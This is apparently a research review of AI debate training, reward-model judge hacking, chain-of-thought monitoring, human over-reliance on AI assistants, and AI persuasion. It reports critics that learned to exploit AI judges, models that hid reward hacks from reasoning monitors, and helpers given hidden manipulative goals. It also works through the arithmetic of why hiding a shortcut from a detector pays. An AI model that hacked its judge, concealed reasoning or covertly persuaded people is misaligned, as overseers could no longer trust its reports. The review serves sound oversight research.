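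The answer key covers only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct. This makes the judge's task harder. If Bob shows that line 6 of Alice's solution is wrong, her answer may still be right by luck, so the judge has to work out the correct answer itself. Debate is appealing partly because a judge can settle a large dispute by checking one small step, and this scoring rule removes some of that advantage.

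The judge was also an AI model with an architecture and training similar to the policy's. The gap between people and a much more capable system may lead to different failures, but the setup resembles one plausible form of AI development, in which each generation of models helps judge the next. Carro and colleagues describe the work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, but they regard preventing judge hacking as an open problem. They also found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges.

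### A critic that exploited the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found more judge hacking. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, the policy's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques that were harsh and emotional, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to say that a solution looked correct in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the other side could no longer reply.

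The last row of the invented table suggests how solutions could improve while verdicts got worse. The critic there makes the judge reject half of the right answers, but the judge rejects wrong ones even more often, so right answers are still more likely to be accepted. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same problem, and a critic that lowers all their scores equally doesn't change the comparison. A developer who wants only the solutions might tolerate this, but it would give them little reason to trust the critic's advice after training.

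Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how capable the policy was at the start of training. The policy in Wells and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word), which left room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions also has few real errors to report, so false complaints may be its main way of winning.

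The strength of the judge probably mattered too. Wells and colleagues mainly used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the judge, and with a stronger judge the rejection of correct solutions grew more slowly. Bob's bluffing against the weakened Gemini judge fits this pattern. The order of turns can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in AB. No experiment has varied the starting ability, the judge and the word limit separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

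### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so some researchers approximate them by selecting from many samples of a fixed model's output. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model estimated the chance that each solution would win. The researchers calculated which solution would be chosen if the proposing side picked its best from $n$ attempts and the critic picked its most damaging critique from $m$. Raising $n$ or $m$ puts more optimization pressure on one side without changing the model.

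The experiments used 28 questions in programming, formal mathematical proof and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, selecting the solution that an unassisted judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, a pattern of reward hacking. Adding a single critique reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. For the proofs, letting the solver think longer helped more than debate.

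Choosing stronger critiques made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiments. Early attempts there with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, so Kenton and colleagues considered it essential to train Bob alongside Alice.

The two results may be compatible, because under selection a trick found on one question doesn't become more common on others. In the earlier example, 1% of wrong answers claimed an independent check, so ten attempts would include such an answer less than 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning works through thousands of questions, and a trick that succeeds once becomes more common on all of them. A fixed critic that misses the trick then misses it everywhere, so a trained critic can contribute more. Arcadia Alignment notes that training may favour universal ways of hacking the judge that its method can't detect, and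 that its questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. Its finding about fixed critics is a reason to include one as a comparison in training experiments, but it isn't enough to conclude that training the critic is unnecessary.

### How training on a detector can teach concealment

A critic that affects the reward is one kind of detector. Others check the policy's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for signs of cheating. Penalising what a detector flags discourages flagged behaviour, but the policy can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by hiding its bad behaviour.

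Suppose a shortcut adds 0.5 to the model's reward and being detected subtracts 1. If the model discusses the shortcut openly and the detector catches it 90% of the time, taking it loses the model 0.4 on average. If the model never mentions the shortcut and the detector catches it only 10% of the time, taking it gains the model 0.4 on average. Doing the task properly earns no extra reward, so training favours the silent shortcut. To remove the incentive, the detector would have to catch more than half of the silent shortcuts. Its overall detection rate is a poor guide to whether it does so while the model still discusses most shortcuts openly.

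Google produced a real example when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which on its own would look like success. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

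If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed all of these. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often, though one small run isn't enough to tell how strong the effect would be elsewhere.

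Such accidents have happened at other companies. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It makes these models' written reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though exposure alone doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

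Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor. Debate training could add such pressure. Bob and the judge never read Alice's private reasoning, so it isn't penalized directly, but the same model writes both that reasoning and the persuasive solution.

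Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its eventual output. The reward uses no monitor, so the model has none to evade. This stage made a model's reasoning easier to monitor after the model had learned to obscure it when trained against a monitor.

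An assistant that helps set rewards can't avoid this pressure in the same way, because its objections are useful only if they affect the verdict. Developers can instead keep a second check out of the reward, such as an answer key for a sample of tasks or a critic the policy has never trained against. Kenton and colleagues used their answer key this way, and without it the baseline's rising reward would have looked like progress.

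## When evaluators rely too much or too little on the assistant

In the training experiments above, AI models gave the verdicts. When a person gives the verdict, its accuracy depends heavily on when they trust the assistant. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. A rater who copies all of the assistant's verdicts never under-relies, but the developer could get the same result by using those verdicts directly.

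### How help can raise accuracy and hide errors

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked crowdworkers whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to fool readers. Without help, the crowdworkers were right 59% of the time. A second group read an explanation from ChatGPT, which included its verdict, and they were right 74% of the time. The results look worse when split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

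| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so its readers gained more accuracy on those than they lost on the rest. On the claims it got wrong, they did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything wrong. The experiment used GPT-3.5, and the exact figures would differ with a newer model, but later studies found the same problem.

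### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an assistant's output cause over-reliance. Their assistant, a Gemini model, checks one sentence of a chatbot's answer at a time. It splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the assistant's confidence.

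These majority verdicts matched trained fact-checkers' labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers without help. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people. The researchers compared nine forms of help on these sentences, each with a separate group of raters, and a tenth group worked alone. The table covers the main forms.

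| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | More accurate | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict only | More accurate | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
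| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with selected evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. With them, raters were more accurate than without help when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3% vs. 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% vs. 61.5%). The quotations may often have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

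Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict had the highest accuracy when the assistant was right, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies they were right on roughly 45% of the sentences the assistant got wrong.

Raters did not over-rely on the opposing reports, a one-turn version of debate, but the reports did not help them either. The reports were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored them. The team had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

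Raters relied too much on the assistant even though the tutorial and the interface both warned that it could be wrong. In another experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus made unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences the assistant got wrong, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

The researchers then used routing, also called hybridisation, to choose between the human and AI verdicts for each item. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of unassisted raters. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and reached 91.3% when the raters saw the search results and evidence. This is an example of human-AI complementarity, in which a combination of people and AI outperforms either alone.

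Some of the last gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence, so the evidence made almost no difference. On the low-confidence sentences, the fullest report now reduced raters' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to make routing look better than it is.

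### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

Shi and colleagues, whose unassisted panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, also tested assistance. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The raters decided, for instance, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and which answers to a question about local customs were true. Each panel's most common answer counted as the human verdict.

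To separate useful help from deference, the researchers split human accuracy by whether an AI model answering the item alone was right:

$$q_0 = P(\text{human right} \mid \text{model wrong}), \qquad q_1 = P(\text{human right} \mid \text{model right})$$

If the model is wrong on a share $m$ of the items, overall human accuracy is

$$(1-m)\,q_1 + m\,q_0$$

In one form of help, called Top-N, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Raters saw them in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, so $m$ was 34.7%. With Top-N, $q_0$ fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while $q_1$ rose by 7.3 points, from about 76% to about 84%. For every 1,000 items, that works out as follows:

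| Human verdicts that were right | Sonnet wrong, 347 items | Sonnet right, 653 items | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| With Top-N | 72 | 545 | 617 |

Per 1,000 items, people with Top-N corrected 55 fewer of Sonnet's errors but got 47 more items right where Sonnet was also right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%.

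In the other form of help, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided each item into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but $q_0$ fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The design was meant to give raters the parts the model found hard, but on the cultural questions Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and the raters mostly reviewed its work.

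Offering alternatives did little to make raters doubt Sonnet's preferred answer, even though they couldn't see which one it preferred. When that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% when comparing chatbot replies. In one deception item, a chatbot told a user that people of their demographic were less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the denial as deceptive. Sonnet preferred the answer that the denial was truthful, and two of the three assisted raters chose that answer, even though the correct one was also on the list.

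These comparisons are observational, because the researchers recruited for each condition in a separate study and their records don't establish random assignment. Some groups were small. In the robot tasks, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 89.7% without help and 81.2% with Top-N, but only 11 people supplied the unassisted ratings. The assistants also had no web search, which the models answering alone could use on two of the datasets. On one of those, a set of factual questions, Top-N reduced accuracy by 26.3 points, and some of that loss may reflect poor advice rather than excessive trust. The fall in $q_0$ matches the earlier fact-checking results, so over-reliance is a likely explanation, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

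Assistance doesn't always lower $q_0$. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave raters two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini on the items where that model was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Unassisted raters were right on only 28.4% of these items, so they had few correct judgements to lose.

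### Why the assistant's misses matter most in training

An assistant that points out a real flaw lowers the policy's reward, but when it misses one, the evaluator must rely on their own judgement. A policy trained on the evaluator's verdicts therefore gets most of its undeserved reward from outputs whose flaws the assistant misses. For wrong outputs that the assistant accepts, the evaluator's false positive rate is $1-q_0$, where $q_0$ is measured only on those outputs.

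As the policy produces more of these outputs, $m$ rises and overall accuracy moves towards $q_0$. With the Top-N figures, assistance improves people's accuracy only while Sonnet is wrong on less than about 31% of items. For the subtask method with Gemini, the limit is about 44%. If training raised Sonnet's error rate to 60% and nothing else changed, people would be right about 52.5% of the time unassisted and 45.8% with Top-N. Shi and colleagues did not train a policy, and training would probably change $q_0$ and $q_1$ too, especially if the policy learned to persuade the evaluator directly.

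An assistant might still be worth using in training if it catches many flaws that people would otherwise miss. But a developer choosing between two assistants with similar average accuracy should prefer the one that leaves $q_0$ higher.

### Why routers miss people's corrections

In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer if either source had one, would therefore reach 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. A real router has to predict which source is right, and wrong predictions can lower accuracy because people were wrong and Sonnet was right on 15.5% of items.

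The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting confidence scores, and human-model pairing. For each, they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two sources alone.

Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were correct. A correct answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one 73% of the time using Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% using Gemini's and 64% using agreement among human raters, where chance is 50%. Developers can rescale these scores so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but this may barely change how the answers rank.

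Models also repeated some mistakes in every attempt. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts often enough that one routing rule blocked 39 human corrections. That rule and two versions of a router that used only the question all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available, in the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions. In the other five datasets, all three missed the same corrections only 3% or 4% of the time. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the AI's confidence gave no useful information on their deception tasks.

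Some routers hardly divided the work between people and the AI. One that Shi and colleagues fitted to both human and AI confidence always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 available human corrections. The router that read the question used written rules about where people do better, drawn from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. It was about one point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance, so the rules apparently did not carry over to the new tasks. Routing was easier for the fact-checking system at Google DeepMind, because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was uncertain.

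Even when a router correctly sends an item to people, the assistant's suggestions can lead them to the wrong answer. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then disclosed the tips in a report to its manager. Three unassisted raters correctly said that the report was not deceptive. Three raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions said it was, though they were less confident than the unassisted group. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to people, but this would have corrected the mistake only if they hadn't seen Sonnet's suggestions.

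### Designs meant to reduce deference

Withholding the verdict has the best support so far. The evidence includes the results from Jain and colleagues and an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people who read Wikipedia passages were about as accurate overall as those who read ChatGPT's explanation, and much more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. Adding the explanation to the passages lowered accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong from 54% to 43%. People took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the explanation alone, so a developer would need more rating time to get the extra independence.

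Giving arguments for both sides has had mixed results. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it reduced over-reliance but also made people less accurate where the one-sided explanation had been right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) randomly assigned high-school graduates to see different kinds of explanation for a model's answers. The questions were science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not have solved the problems themselves.

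People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and rejected 47% of the wrong ones. Adding a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 75% but lowered rejection of wrong ones to 42%. Arguments for and against the answer raised both rates above the answer-only level, to 68% and 53%. But each group had only 25 people, who judged eight problems each, so a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% of right answers but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw no reasoning.

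Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), it has reduced deference in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that the most effective versions are often the most frustrating. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the human's answer first in oversight tasks but did not test this.

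Whether an explanation helps may depend on how hard it is to check. In five experiments with 731 people (also summarised in *AI Watchdog*), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This fits the argument for critics that point to one line of code.

Reducing over-reliance is not enough if people then ignore good advice. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions made people less willing to follow a language model's wrong advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. A useful test must therefore report both $q_0$ and $q_1$.

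### The case for leaving the verdict to AI

If people mostly copy the assistant or make its verdicts worse, a developer could save money and time by using the AI alone. Xu and colleagues' results are the best evidence for doing so. They compared GPT-5-mini with ordinary crowdworkers on 1,586 questions covering specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 49.9%. Routing items between them reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the model alone from chance. The CriticGPT results suggested that human-AI teams can also fall short in critique writing.

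Another reason people and Sonnet nearly tied in the larger study is that Shi and colleagues chose tasks that AI models found hard. They dropped several datasets on which AI had almost no errors left to correct, including one about hidden backdoors in programs, where a screening model scored 95.8%. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also existed when they collected the human ratings in July and August 2026. A developer using a better judge on more ordinary tasks might gain little from adding crowdworkers.

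The main reply is that people and AI models make different errors, so a less accurate judge can still be a useful second opinion. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than they were overall. On one group of robot tasks, people rightly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at accepting safe requests. It accepted 15 that people refused, while people accepted one that Sonnet refused.

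Those corrections are valuable even if no router can identify them in advance. A developer could have unassisted people check a random sample of the AI's verdicts and investigate the disagreements, which might reveal that the AI judge keeps accepting one kind of unsafe plan. This wouldn't correct every reward, but it could show where the judge needs retraining. Experts might contribute more than the crowdworkers in these studies, particularly on questions that require specialist knowledge.

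Jain and colleagues add that a policy that has learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses may be less able to fool a combination of judges, and that developers shouldn't fully trust AI raters that might sabotage the process. Both are reasons to expect human judgement to remain useful, but their experiments tested neither.

A commenter on the team's article argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, making the committee unnecessary. The commenter also thought relying on real people would make the system easier to manipulate. Bridgers and colleagues replied that developers would still need human input to check whether the predictions were accurate, and to keep checking as people's values changed.

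## Whether assistance makes evaluators harder to persuade

The raters in the over-reliance studies mostly judged material that nobody had optimised to persuade them. But training on human approval rewards whatever wins approval, including convincing arguments for wrong answers. An assistant then has to help evaluators resist persuasion as well as find the policy's mistakes.

### How persuasive models have become

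In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold typed conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In most of the experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for around 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

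Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded people to give more to charity than professional canvassers did. After a conversation, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

The models seem to win by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely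 correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were wrong.

That result is some evidence from people in favor of the word limit in Google DeepMind's debate training. Without the limit, the critic won almost every argument before an AI judge.

### Voters can leave the conversation

Persuasion effects that are strong in experiments may be weaker in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with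 21 points for the single open conversation.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the persuasion found in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

Neither argument is very reassuring about paid evaluators. A voter can ignore a chatbot or change the subject, but a rater's job is to read the output, which is always about the question the rater has to decide. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even a short-lived effect can matter in training, because a rating enters the training data within minutes and a rater's later change of mind doesn't alter it. Raters may also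 start with no opinion about whether a program works or a proof is sound. In the policy conversations, the models' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

Evaluators have some advantages over voters because they are paid to be right and can often run the code or look up the source. Political attitudes also have no answer key, so a person who changes their mind about housing policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake. To find out whether assistance protects evaluators, researchers need questions with known answers.

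### What an opponent adds

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. Each gave a verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a second verdict. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

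These averages don't show how differently people responded to a false argument depending on whether it was opposed. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in about 60% of sessions when a lone consultant argued for the wrong one, but in only about 13% when the wrong side had an opponent. An ordinary rater's situation is closer to the first, because the rater hears only from the policy.

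A lone consultant had more trouble misleading sceptical judges, who abandoned a right answer in 39% of the equivalent sessions. Debate's lead over consultancy in that group was small and could be due to chance. The sessions also came from a small number of people who each judged several claims, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if every session had a different judge.

Carro and colleagues tested several protocols with 507 people, using scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which made them more likely to accept false statements about related matters. In the debate protocol, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after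 it. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's score rose 16 points but ended not far above the 50% that judges would have scored by guessing between the two statements. The consultancy group had started ten points higher and had less to gain from correcting false beliefs. After the conversations, the two groups were only about nine points apart.

In another condition, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the correction carried over, but the score was not significantly above chance.

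A developer could get more accurate verdicts from such judges by taking their confidence into account. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. However, keeping only the confident verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of them, and the filter would become less reliable if a policy learned to make judges confident.

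AI judges responded less predictably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and made no significant difference to the other four commercial models. It cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the larger models probably had most of them already.

### A private adviser

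*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to debate in which a "warden" model reads a person's conversation with another model as it happens. After each turn, the warden either sends the person a private note about possible manipulation or stays silent. It can't see the other model's hidden reasoning, and it can't block or rewrite any messages.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI helper. They chose a job candidate, decided which folders a coding agent could open, picked a business strategy and invested in a fund. In two of the four, the helper had a hidden goal, such as steering the investor into a fund with a high broker's fee. Adding a warden cut the helper's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was watching. The drop ranged from 45 percentage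 points in the investment task to 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the helper was honest, people made the appropriate choice 8.6 points less often with a warden. In hiring, it flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it raised doubts about a sound argument for the fund with the best expected return. Some of the caution did little harm, since people who refused a coding agent access to a folder often offered to upload the files it needed.

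Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If $x$ is the share of conversations with a manipulative helper, and every wrong decision costs the same, the warden breaks even when

$$35.0\,x = 8.6\,(1-x)$$

which gives an $x$ of about 20%. For a consumer product where most conversations are honest, this warden would cause more bad decisions than it prevented, unless the ones it prevented were much more serious.

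The trade-off looks better for training, because the policy's incentive to be right, $p - f$, doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong at the start. If the decisions in this experiment were treated as ratings, the warden would lower $f$ by 35.0 points and $p$ by 8.6, so the incentive would grow by about 26 points.

That assumes the policy doesn't adapt to the warden. The manipulative helper in the study was an ordinary model that was prompted to manipulate, and nobody had trained it against the warden. A policy in training could learn which kinds of persuasion the warden fails to detect.

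It is also unclear whether the warden worked because its advice was good or because its presence put people on their guard. In simulations where an AI model played the decision-maker, telling that model to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens, but not as well as the best ones. The most encouraging result for overseeing stronger systems in these simulations was that a warden no more capable than the model it protected cut the success rate of manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%. A warden as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. But simulated people were a poor guide to real ones, because any single model made much more uniform choices than the human participants did.

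### Rhetoric inside a debate

A debate can also go wrong when one side argues more cleverly than the other. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewrites fell into four categories: anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon and verbosity.

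Each of 369 people read one debate and named the guilty party, with a bonus for getting it right. On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It worked for either side, so it weakened the link between winning and being right.

No category had a significant effect by itself. The four estimates lay between 7.1 and 11.1 points, and the experiment was too small to tell whether they differ. Most of the evidence therefore concerns rhetoric as a whole, and a developer couldn't use it to decide which habit to penalise first.

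The team's selection of debates probably makes the effect look larger than it would for randomly chosen rhetoric. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Reinforcement learning also favors arguments that sway the judge, so this selection isn't entirely artificial, but the 8.6-point effect was measured on rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI model.

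Only one side in each debate used the rhetorical strategies. When the same model trains on both sides, each side could learn the same strategies, and some of their effects might cancel out. The verdicts might still become noisier, since a judge weighing two long, jargon-filled speeches has less attention left for the evidence. If a policy instead defends its answer against a short critique, the contest isn't equal. Liu and colleagues tested none of these possibilities. They note that they instructed the models to use the strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce them.

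They also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but each story had a fixed speaking order. The truthful side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because two of the mysteries were easier. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found the opposite bias, towards the second speaker. Showing each debate to different judges in both orders would remove the problem with little extra effort.

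People who noticed the rhetoric were more likely to resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the side that used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who have just voted against a speaker may be quicker to call that speaker biased.

### True statements that leave a false impression

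Debate's defenders mostly hope to make lying a losing strategy. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters who don't lie still have a lot of freedom. Many different sets of true statements can support a correct verdict, and a debater can choose which to present, in what order and how to frame them.

In the dispute over the waste-collection contract, Model B can win by citing the line on page 271 that limits the amendment to recycling. It can still win if it also lists, accurately, every collection the contractor ever missed. The judge would then rule correctly that the city can't leave the contract this year, but might become determined not to renew it. Model A gains nothing by supplying the contractor's good record, because that record isn't relevant to the verdict.

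Holland and colleagues describe the problem as an optimisation with two objectives. A debater chooses its strategy $\sigma$ to

$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}[\Phi(\sigma) + \lambda \Psi(\sigma)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Phi(\sigma)] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Phi$ is success at the official task, such as winning the debate, and $\Psi$ is success at some hidden aim. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the hidden aim counts, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable performance on the task. The more strategies there are that win, the more room a debater has to pick one that also serves the hidden aim.

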